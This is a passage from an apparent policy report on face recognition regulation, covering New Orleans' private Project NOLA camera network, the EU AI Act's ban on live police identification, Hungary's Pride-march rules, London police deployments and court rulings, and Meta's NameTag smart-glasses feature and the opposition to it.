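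In April 2026, Stanley (2026) wrote in the ACLU article *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the council had ultimately refused to enact the proposal. No replacement appears to have passed since. Moreno, who had supported the 2020 ban, is now mayor. Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said "No"* that the city decided on August 31, 2026, not to apply for a federal grant that pays for high-tech policing in exchange for help with deportations.

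### Arrests, the jailbreak and Randal Reid

Project NOLA says its face recognition cameras contributed to at least 34 arrests between early 2023 and spring 2025, compared with one credited to the state center. The comparison is less favorable to Project NOLA than it looks, because the state center tries to name unknown suspects, while live alerts often find people whom police can already name. The figure of 34 also comes from Project NOLA's Facebook posts, which a police sergeant said sometimes exaggerated the technology's role. Violent crime in New Orleans was at a historic low by 2025, but it had also fallen in much of the country, so the decline is not clear evidence that the cameras reduced crime.

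Supporters' best example is the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail on May 16, 2025. Kirkpatrick said police used face recognition that day to identify one of them. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that Project NOLA tracked the man. Live face recognition suits such a search because the police have recent photos, everyone on the list is a fugitive, and the search is urgent. The escape is a better argument for a temporary emergency watch list than for a permanent list of people a private group suspects. It is also unclear whether police would have found the man as quickly without the cameras.

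Kirkpatrick also complained of a "double standard", because state police and federal agencies still received the alerts she had turned off for her own officers. She cited the attack on Bourbon Street that killed 14 people on New Year's Day 2025 as another reason to use the technology. But an independent report on the police response recommended exploring drones and other new tools, not face recognition.

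Opponents often cite the arrest of Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail after face recognition wrongly linked him to a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The sheriff's office in neighboring Jefferson Parish obtained the warrant after a search using a stored surveillance image, although Agaro (2025) blames the New Orleans police in *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for EPIC. The case is therefore not evidence about the accuracy of Project NOLA's cameras. It does show that investigators can trust a false match enough to seek a warrant even when they have time to check it, and an officer responding to a live alert has only minutes to do so.

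Nobody outside Project NOLA can measure how often its alerts are wrong. Green challenged critics to name cases of abuse, but they have no logs to search. Public-records laws do not cover the group, and the police say they have no records of using face recognition. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, told the Post that Lagarde does not have to disclose matches that could be critical evidence in court. Officers did not disclose the match in their reports for most of the arrests for which the Post obtained detailed records.

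### A law that did not bind the camera network

Police in other cities with bans got face searches from neighboring departments, which are at least public bodies. In New Orleans the supplier was a private group that the ordinance did not regulate. Lagarde argues that this makes the system more accountable because the people who host the cameras can unplug them, but that gives no control to the people whose faces the cameras scan.

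Lagarde also decides what the police may see. In September 2025 he cut off their remote access to all his cameras after someone gave his footage of a homicide to a television production company. He restored their access after meeting Kirkpatrick on November 4, but Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that the live alerts stayed off.

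Stanley reports, however, that officers were still asking for face searches in November 2025. Emails obtained by Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer in New Orleans, show them sending Lagarde photos of suspects. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint, saying that such requests were not a "use" of face recognition. Wollenweber says the department never ordered officers to stop. But in Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*, Project NOLA says that supervisors threatened officers with discipline for using its system, and that requests for footage fell by nearly 80 percent after May 2025. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were informal.

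The ordinance gave Kirkpatrick a reason to turn off the app alerts, but it could not stop Project NOLA from scanning faces, keeping a watch list or alerting state and federal agencies. A stricter rule could forbid the police to request or accept any face recognition result from a private group, and require someone outside the department to investigate complaints. To stop the scanning, the city would have to regulate the cameras, as Portland did when it extended its ban to private businesses. New Orleans could start with its own property, where the police have allowed Project NOLA to install cameras.

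## The European Union's ban on live face recognition by police

Each American ban covers one city or state, but in Europe a coalition asked for a law covering the whole European Union. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited most live face recognition by police in nearly all member states. The ban is much narrower than the coalition wanted, and each national parliament decides whether its police may use the exceptions.

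### Reclaim Your Face

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign with its partners in November 2020. They began by investigating and challenging local systems, according to EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021). Their demand for a ban was pre-emptive in most of Europe, but a few cameras were already running. The Italian city of Como, for example, had introduced face recognition in a park in 2019.

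The coalition wanted to end what it called biometric mass surveillance. In the proposal that the European Commission (2021) registered on January 7, 2021, the organizers asked for a law to permanently end "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data" that can lead to mass surveillance. The law would have covered companies as well as police, and recordings as well as live video.

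The registration opened a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition asking the Commission to propose a law. EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021) explains that it needed a million signatures and support in at least seven countries. When it closed on August 1, 2022, the coalition had almost 80,000 signatures, nearly 30,000 of them from Germany. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) gives the pandemic and the campaigners' refusal to buy targeted advertising on social media as reasons for the shortfall. Only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and all six had used such advertising.

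The campaign did better with officials. On June 21, 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a ban about as broad as the one the coalition wanted. Their statement, *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), asked the EU to prohibit automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in public places "in any context". They argued that such systems would mean "the end of anonymity in those places" and called for a precautionary approach. Members of the European Parliament who favored a ban could now cite the EU's own privacy regulators as well as campaigners.

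Reclaim Your Face also lists national successes. Italy's data protection authority rejected a live system that the police had acquired, Portugal's government withdrew a bill on video surveillance and face recognition, and Germany's incoming government promised in November 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public. The coalition grew to 76 organizations around that time. The list of successes is the campaigners' own, and they do not show how much they influenced each decision.

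### From the Commission's draft to the final Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months after the coalition began collecting signatures. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, published slides that list four prohibited practices in the proposal and describe three of the bans as absolute. The fourth ban, on live biometric identification by police in public places, had exceptions. According to the slides, the Commission kept the list "deliberately narrow" to avoid hindering innovation.

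The Parliament went further. In October 2021 it adopted a non-binding report calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. In May 2022, after 53 organizations sent an open letter, both of its lead negotiators on the Act publicly supported a ban. On June 14, 2023, the full Parliament endorsed a negotiating position that prohibited live recognition in public places, with no exceptions.

| Text | Live recognition by police in public | Live recognition by others in public | Searches of recorded footage |
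|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's demand, 2021 | Banned | Banned | Banned if indiscriminate |
| Commission's draft, April 2021 | Banned, with three exceptions | Not banned | Not banned |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Banned | Banned | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | Banned, with three exceptions | Not banned | Allowed under conditions |

National governments wanted exceptions for their police. By November 2023 the Parliament was considering allowing limited live use in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. Negotiators reached a deal on December 9 after a three-day session. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* notes that the deal departed from the full ban the Parliament had backed in June. The Parliament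 gave its final approval on March 13, 2024, and the Council gave its own on May 21, according to European Sources Online.

The final text on live recognition closely resembles the Commission's first draft, but the Parliament won tighter limits. The draft would have let police look for suspects in 32 categories of crime that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Act lists 16 categories and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras, the method that made Clearview AI's search engine possible. *Prohibited AI Practices* lists two further bans, on inferring emotions at work or in schools and on using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or sexual orientation, both with some exemptions.

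The campaign probably helped persuade the Parliament to support a total ban, since it had lobbied the lead negotiators directly. That position gave the Parliament something to concede in negotiations. But the Commission had put a partial ban in its draft before most of the lobbying, so the campaign does not deserve all the credit for Article 5(1)(h), the clause on live recognition.

### How Article 5(1)(h) works

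The clause prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The definitions are in the Act itself, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024):

- **Real-time** means that the system captures, compares and identifies people without significant delay. Short delays still count, so that police cannot avoid the ban by pausing the software briefly.
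- **Publicly accessible** covers any physical place, publicly or privately owned, that an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they need a ticket. Shops, stations and stadiums qualify, but border control areas and prisons do not.
- **Law enforcement** means preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, or carrying out sentences. It includes work that others do on behalf of the police.

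Under the last definition, a European police force could not avoid the ban by hiring a private camera network to run the scans. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a network that scanned faces on its own initiative and then offered police tips, as Project NOLA did in New Orleans, though EU data protection law would still apply.

The exceptions allow live recognition only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

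1. finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
3. locating or identifying someone suspected of a listed crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

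Police can use the exceptions only if their member state passes a law permitting some or all of them, and a state may set stricter rules or allow none. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the exceptions as options for national governments. Without such a law, police have no lawful way to use live recognition. The clause does not bind Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU policing and justice rules. Ireland has a narrower, conditional opt-out.

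Where a national law exists, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. They also need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority, which must limit the time, the area and the people sought. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* requires them to stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also notify two regulators of each use, and may not rely on a match alone to make a decision that harms someone.

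Even a lawful search scans everyone who walks past, so the exceptions limit how often passers-by lose their anonymity but do not preserve it.

Violating the ban can lead to a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's annual turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But police forces have no turnover, and the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The largest penalties may therefore never apply to the police, whom the ban mainly concerns.

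### What the coalition did not get

The clause forbids only the use of live recognition, whereas for most of the other prohibited practices the Act also bans putting the product on the market. A European company may therefore still develop a live recognition system and sell it, for instance to a police force abroad, so the clause is weaker than a ban on the capability itself.

Police may also search recorded footage. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats live and retrospective systems differently. The Act classes retrospective systems as high-risk, a category it regulates instead of banning. Police looking for a specific suspect or convicted person must ask a court or an administrative authority for approval within 48 hours. They don't need approval when they are first trying to identify a suspect from evidence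 of a crime, which is the most common reason for a detective to run a search. In October 2026, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters.

The ban restricts border authorities less than city police. The Act does not count passport halls as public spaces, and immigration control counts as law enforcement only when officers are pursuing a crime. The Act also exempts national security and defense, so a government could try to avoid the ban by describing an operation as national security, though courts could review that description.

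### After February 2025

The prohibition took effect on February 2, 2025, and national authorities could enforce it from August 2. On February 4, the Commission published guidelines, which do not bind courts. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, repeats one of the guidelines' examples of illegal use, in which police install mobile cameras with face recognition in a shopping mall to identify wanted people.

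The definitions of "publicly accessible space" and "significant delay" still leave room for argument. Hojsík, Ódor and other members of the European Parliament (2024) asked the European Commission how to tell a publicly accessible space from other places, such as the area around a school. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* suggests that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the scene. On that reading, police could film a demonstration, wait until the crowd goes home and then identify everyone in it without breaking the ban on live use.

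It is unclear how many member states have passed laws to use the exceptions, and no fine for illegal live recognition appears to have become public. The absence of public fines could mean that police are obeying the ban or that nobody is checking.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the clause on live recognition unchanged and banned AI tools that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. It also delayed the rules for high-risk systems (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). These systems include retrospective face recognition, so people identified from recordings will wait longer for the Act's protections.

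### Hungary and the Pride marches

Hungary tested the distinction between live and retrospective searches within weeks. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's government had parliament ban events that broke its "child protection" law, which restricted what minors could be shown about homosexuality. The ban was aimed at Pride marches. The new rules let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned march and fine them up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros.

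None of the Act's three exceptions could cover this, because attending a banned march was a petty offense that did not carry a four-year sentence. The government's best defense was that the searches were not live. Hungarian police send images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photos. The ban would probably apply if the institute did this during a march, but probably not if it did so a week later to send out fines. A person deciding whether to march would have as much to fear from the later search as from the live one.

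AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*, a joint petition with EDRi and other groups, argued that the case showed how governments could use such systems "to criminalize entire groups of people". The signatories asked member states to adopt national bans without exceptions. Such a ban would not have helped in Hungary, where the government itself wanted the power, but it would protect people in other countries if a later government wanted the same power.

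Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest in June 2025 despite the ban on the Pride march. Nobody has publicly confirmed that police ran face searches on them. Prosecutors charged a mayor and an activist over events in Budapest and Pécs but dropped the charges on June 4, 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026). Hungary had a new government by then.

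The law took longer to change. Later that month, HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that police had accepted plans for the next Budapest march but that rules they could use against the marchers were still in force. In September, after an EU court ruling, the new government moved to amend the child protection law (Euronews, *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law*, 2026). Parliament voted in October to remove the law's anti-LGBTQ+ provisions (Euronews, *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law*, 2026). Human Rights Watch had welcomed the reforms in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) but warned that more was needed. It is unclear whether parliament has also withdrawn the power to use face recognition for petty offenses, which a future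 government could use against other protesters.

An election and a court case about discrimination therefore did more to protect the marchers than the AI Act did. No regulator is known to have used the Act against the Hungarian police.

### British police without a dedicated law

The United Kingdom left the EU before the AI Act and has no statute specific to police face recognition. Police forces rely on their general powers, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies. London's Metropolitan Police first tested live recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and have used it operationally since 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. In 2025 they scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, about three for every 10,000 faces.

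The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarizes the force's annual report for the year to September 2025, which counted 962 arrests, over a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. According to the BBC, the same report recorded ten false alerts. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about one alert in a hundred was wrong, so the record is good even by the measure that critics prefer. That record also depends on the match threshold. The Metropolitan Police cite independent tests that found the software balanced across ethnicity and gender at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but no statute prevents a force from setting a lower threshold.

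Live face recognition can correctly flag people whom police do not want to arrest. Big Brother Watch objected that most people flagged in the annual report were not wanted for arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 were stopped because they were registered sex offenders, which police may consider a useful check but critics may consider unjustified.

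Police have also moved from vans to fixed cameras. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, they mounted cameras on street furniture and monitored them remotely while officers waited nearby. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year. That figure does not separate the effect of the cameras from that of the extra officers or of any wider fall in crime across London.

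### The courts and the British government's plans

British courts have reviewed the rules that police forces write for themselves. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, partly because the force had no clear criteria for whom it put on a watch list or where it used face recognition cameras. The Metropolitan Police later adopted a more detailed policy, which Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged. Officers had stopped Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

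They lost on April 21, 2026. According to the court's summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows live recognition in three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. Senior officers must approve each deployment and weigh its effect on rights, including the risk of deterring protest. The judges held that these limits kept officers from acting on a whim.

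The ruling settles less than the police suggested when they called it a victory for public safety. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that live recognition was unlawful in principle or disproportionate, and they brought no claim under equality law. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, stresses that this narrow challenge left many questions open. Thompson and Carlo planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

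An ordinary deployment of live face recognition by police in London would probably be illegal in nearly all of the EU. It closely resembles the shopping-mall example in the Commission's guidelines, the police search for thousands of people at once, and they approve the deployment themselves instead of asking a judge.

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Critics told Computer Weekly that the Met was "rushing ahead" without regulation (*Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, 2026). Akiko Hart, director of the civil liberties group Liberty, asked the force to pause until a law was in place (Foot, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, 2026). By then, both Liberty and Big Brother Watch were asking for a moratorium tied to legislation.

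The British government wants to both regulate and expand live face recognition by police. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on November 4, it promised a statute and an independent oversight body. That body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, and police would have to use independently tested software. The government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live face recognition in England and Wales.

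The law would allow live recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. With more than 17,000 names on a watch list, as at Oxford Circus in February 2026, officers could reasonably believe that about central London on any day. The law's effect will depend largely on how it defines necessity and proportionality. William Webster, who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, raised that question in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plans but asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the statute and which it would leave to a code of practice. He had seen forces follow different practices, and expected face recognition to spread to existing camera networks, drones and body cameras.

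When Webster published his statement on November 17, the government had not yet presented the bill to Parliament. The police planned to switch on permanent cameras in Oxford Street in December.

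## Meta's smart glasses: a demand made before launch

Laws that restrict police face recognition do not stop a private person from wearing a camera that identifies passers-by. Meta makes camera glasses with EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. In February 2026 The New York Times revealed that Meta planned to add face recognition to the glasses, and within two months two coalitions had asked it to drop the plan. By then Meta had begun adding the software to its phone app, though the public did not learn this until June.

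### Earlier retreats by Google and Meta

Google faced the same question in 2013, when it was testing Glass, a camera and small display worn like glasses. After members of Congress asked about face recognition, Google said it would not add the feature without strong privacy protections and, for the time being, would not approve face recognition apps from other developers. Glass never became a mass-market product, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015, so the company gave up little by making the promise.

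Meta gave up a working product, Facebook software that recognized people in users' photos and suggested their names. In November 2021 Meta shut it down, citing "growing societal concerns", and deleted more than a billion faceprints (also called face templates), according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*. Lawsuits over the feature, which eventually cost Meta $2 billion in Illinois and Texas, gave the company another reason to end it.

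The shutdown applied to Facebook's photo tags, not to every future product. The same year, Meta considered adding face recognition to its first Ray-Ban glasses but decided against it because of technical problems and ethical concerns, according to Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of the Times story. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, was still interested in the idea in 2023. In Semafor's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the generative AI craze*, he imagined a wearer asking someone's permission before telling the glasses to remember their face. He called this a "very high friction consent flow", meaning people would find it a nuisance.

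### The plan for Name Tag

The Times story of February 13, 2026, relied on internal documents and four people involved in the plans. The feature, which Meta's staff called Name Tag, would let a wearer identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Meta hoped to release it as early as that year.

Meta had commercial reasons to try again. EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025, and competitors such as OpenAI were preparing wearable devices. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted face recognition to set the glasses apart and make their assistant more useful. Meta was also working on "super sensing" glasses, whose cameras would run continuously to record the wearer's day. Current models record only when the wearer activates them.

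In a May 2025 memo, staff in Meta's hardware division acknowledged that the feature carried "safety and privacy risks". They planned to offer it first to attendees of a conference for the blind and then to the general public. They also wrote that they would launch in a "dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups they expected to attack them would have "their resources focused on other concerns".

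The memo is unusually direct evidence of how a company regards its critics. The staff who wrote it expected opposition to be harmful enough to plan around, but they hoped to avoid it rather than answer it. Meta did not offer Name Tag at the 2025 conference, but the coalitions' letters cannot explain that postponement because neither coalition wrote to Meta until months later.

Meta told the Times that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach "if and before we roll anything out". Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes another statement, in which Meta said that competitors offered this type of product but "we do not".

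### The letters

Opponents first turned to regulators. On the day of the Times story, the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged state enforcers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. It wrote that the feature "must not be allowed to reach the market". On March 17, Senators Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley asked Meta how it would obtain consent, handle biometric data, test for bias and prevent misuse. Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses* reports that they gave the company until April 6 to respond.

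Sixty-four organizations, led by the Consumer Federation of America and the women's rights group UltraViolet Action, signed the March 31 letter. They called the plan a "creepy and unacceptable escalation of surveillance" and urged Meta to reverse course, but did not list detailed conditions (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). They sent the letter to Meta and EssilorLuxottica and, according to EPIC, to the White House, the FTC, the Justice Department, several state attorneys general and the leaders of key congressional committees.

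On April 13, two weeks later, 75 organizations wrote to Zuckerberg. The national ACLU and its Massachusetts and New York affiliates led them, and more than a dozen of the 75 had also signed the March letter. Some, including EFF and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, had campaigned against face recognition on police body cameras. The Policing Project, whose founder Barry Friedman had sat on Axon's ethics board, signed too.

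The April letter, which ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published, calls face recognition in consumer glasses "a red line society must not cross". Its signatories wanted Meta to halt and publicly disavow its plans, and asked for six long-term commitments. Meta should:

- release no face recognition feature for any of its wearable devices;
- disclose known cases in which people used its wearables for stalking, harassment, or domestic or sexual violence, and how it responded;
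- disclose any discussions with law enforcement, including immigration agencies, about using the devices or their data;
- disclose any internal plans to approach such agencies;
- consult civil society, affected communities and independent privacy experts before deciding to put biometric identification into consumer devices;
- stop opposing laws that would require explicit consent before it collects or processes biometric data.

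The commitment to consult is hard to reconcile with the ban, because if Meta may never release the feature on a wearable, it has nothing to consult about, except perhaps the feature's use on other kinds of device. The signatories may have wanted a fallback in case Meta refused the ban. Their main demand covered release but not development, so Meta could have met it while keeping the software in its laboratory.

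### Why the signatories rejected safeguards

The April signatories wrote that "product design changes, opt-out mechanisms, or incremental safeguards" could not resolve their concerns, mainly because they saw no way to obtain meaningful consent from everyone a wearer looks at. Only the person who buys the glasses can accept Meta's terms. An opt-out would put the burden on people who may never have heard of the feature and cannot tell when a stranger is using it.

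Design changes have already proved weak on the existing glasses. A white light shows when the wearer is recording, but Horne (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, reports that some people physically disable it to film secretly. Even a light that nobody could disable would show a passer-by only that the camera was on, not that the wearer had learned their name.

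Most of the harms in the letter would happen when the glasses identify someone correctly. A stalker could learn a victim's name, or an opponent of abortion could identify everyone entering a clinic. Federal agents could identify protesters, and the signatories cite a report that a border agent had already worn Meta's glasses on an immigration raid in Los Angeles. They broaden their appeal by adding that activists could use the glasses to find and harass company executives and politicians' staff. They also mention racial bias in the software.

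Their best example also shows the limits of asking one company for a promise. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to PimEyes, a commercial face search service, and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Meta had not supplied the face recognition, so a promise from Meta would not have stopped them. But the students had to assemble their system from separate products. If face recognition were built into millions of pairs, owners who would never assemble a surveillance tool might still use it.

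### What WIRED found in the app

On June 4, 2026, the technology magazine WIRED reported that Meta had put code for the feature, under the name NameTag, into Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Core parts of the system had been in the app since January, before the Times story and both letters.

EFF examined the app and confirmed the finding. The software would turn each new face in the glasses' view into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers, check it against a database on the wearer's phone and alert the wearer to any match. This is live face recognition with a private watch list, although the list might contain only the wearer's friends.

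Ordinary users could not use the feature, but EFF called the code "present and active" because a researcher had made it work. The researcher connected a phone to a computer, added a face to the database and issued a few commands, and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete dormant face recognition pipeline*, a separate analysis of the Android app, found three face models, a database, working notifications and a "Connections" screen for users. The analysis included running a test image through the whole process, but it did not treat the presence of this machinery as proof that Meta was using it on the public.

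That distinction is Meta's best defense. Software companies often ship unfinished code that users cannot reach, and they abandon some of it. Meta's statement that it did not offer such a product was therefore narrowly true. But a database, alerts and a screen for users go well beyond "thinking through options". Readers of Meta's February statement would not have guessed that these parts were already on millions of phones.

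Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the system also stored unrecognized faces on the phone. If Meta had released it in that form, a wearer's phone could have kept faceprints of bystanders who had never met the wearer. Keeping the data on the phone would protect it from some misuse by Meta, but not from misuse by the phone's owner.

### The removal

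Meta's next update, on June 5, removed nearly all the code, including the face models, the database and the "Person recognized" alerts, according to EFF. Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's report. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the reporting "shoddy" and "intellectually dishonest", and Bosworth called it "incredibly misleading".

The denial is hard to believe. The code had stayed in the app for about five months, through the Times story, two coalition letters and a letter from three senators, and it disappeared one day after a magazine described it. Bad publicity is a far simpler explanation than a planned clean-up that happened to fall on that day, but such a coincidence is possible, and no internal record has come out that would settle the matter.

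The coalitions' influence on this decision is less certain. Meta did not remove the code when they wrote, and WIRED's evidence evidently had a more immediate effect than their arguments. But the letters had made the feature controversial before the code became public. EFF said that "we won this round" but did not consider the change permanent, since Meta would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring the system back or what it had done with any data from internal tests. Meta could also remove the code from the app without deleting it from its own computers, and could restore it in a later update as easily as it had removed it.

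### The case for the feature

A month later, Bosworth confirmed that Meta was still exploring face recognition for the glasses. In an interview reported by Social Media Today, he said that the most common request from blind users was to know who was in the room. A group for veterans with brain injuries had made a similar request, because its members struggled to remember people and their history with them. There are also people with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognize faces. Bosworth added that anyone who forgets names at parties would find the feature useful.

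Some organizations that work with blind people agree. Mike Buckley is chief executive of Be My Eyes, which makes technology for people with little or no sight. He told the Times that he had discussed such glasses with Meta for a year and that they were "so important and powerful" for this group. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, knew of no specific plan to offer the glasses at its conference but would support one. Even the three senators who questioned Meta in March accepted that the technology may offer "real benefits" to blind users, according to Senator Markey's office (2026).

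Bosworth also argued that the feature would not identify strangers. He said the glasses would recognize only people the wearer had met in person and chosen to save, and that the data would stay encrypted on the wearer's device. This design is narrower than either option in the Times story, and how much of the coalition's case still applies depends on the differences.

| Who could be recognized | Where the option appeared | Effect on strangers |
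|---|---|---|
| People the wearer has met and saved | Bosworth, July 2026 | The glasses may scan them but cannot name them |
| People connected to the wearer on a Meta platform | The Times, February 2026 | The glasses may scan them but cannot name them |
| Anyone with a public account on a Meta site such as Instagram | The Times, February 2026 | The glasses can name many of them |

Under Bosworth's version, a wearer could not learn the name of a stranger on the subway or of a patient entering a clinic, so the letter's most alarming examples would no longer apply. The feature would also tell a stalker little about a victim he already recognizes by sight. The risk would grow with "super sensing" glasses, which could detect people the wearer overlooked and record when and where they appeared.

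The coalition answers that the technology itself is dangerous, whatever limits a company sets at launch. Those limits are software settings, and Meta had considered a version that would cover public accounts. The plan to start with blind users and then expand to everyone supports the suspicion that the most sympathetic use would make the others easier to introduce. In February, EFF had compared the plan to an Amazon Ring camera feature for finding lost dogs, which the public rejected after realizing that Amazon could adapt it for mass surveillance.

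This answer explains why the signatories distrust Meta, but it does not address the needs of blind people, whom neither coalition letter mentions. A ban on all face recognition in wearables would deny them a tool for recognizing friends, which sighted people can do unaided. Meta could offer the feature only to people with a relevant disability and require consent from each person whose face they save. The coalition might reply that Meta would have to check users' medical conditions and could drop the restriction later. Those are serious problems, but they concern enforcement and Meta's record more than any harm from helping a blind person recognize a relative.

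As of July 2026, Meta had not launched or renounced the feature, and Bosworth's remarks make it difficult to say that the company had shelved it. The June removal took the software off users' phones, but Meta had not made the lasting commitment the coalition had asked for.

### A lawsuit and a Senate inquiry

In September 2026 the dispute reached federal court in the Northern District of Illinois. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) describes a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of many people, brought by Francisco Alvarez of Illinois, Jeremy Wahl of California and their minor children. They allege that Meta trained and tested NameTag on photos from Facebook and Instagram without consent, including photos of people who used neither service. The court has not yet decided whether this is true.

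The families are challenging how Meta built the feature, whereas the coalitions had only asked Meta not to release one. If developing the software broke the law, Meta could be liable even if it never releases the feature. Illinois is a favorable place to bring such a claim because its biometric privacy law lets individuals sue, and Meta has already paid $650 million to settle a case under that law over Facebook's photo tags.

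On October 29, Wyden and Markey opened an inquiry into the glasses. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that it concerns allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent and that Meta trains its AI models on those images. According to Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026), the senators asked whether Meta had carried out detailed human rights checks and safety tests. In their letter to Zuckerberg, they described the glasses as "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

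The inquiry therefore covers what the cameras already do, with or without face recognition. The senators asked Meta to answer by November 25, but two senators acting on their own cannot compel a company to reply. No federal statute specifically forbids face recognition in consumer glasses, so outside the states with biometric privacy laws, Meta can largely decide for itself whether to launch it.

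## Face recognition rules made after harm: wrongful arrests, Rite Aid and biometric privacy suits

The September 2026 suit over Name Tag seeks to hold Meta liable for something it has allegedly already done. Much of American law on face recognition has also developed through suits and regulators' orders against police departments, shops and technology companies that were already using it.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

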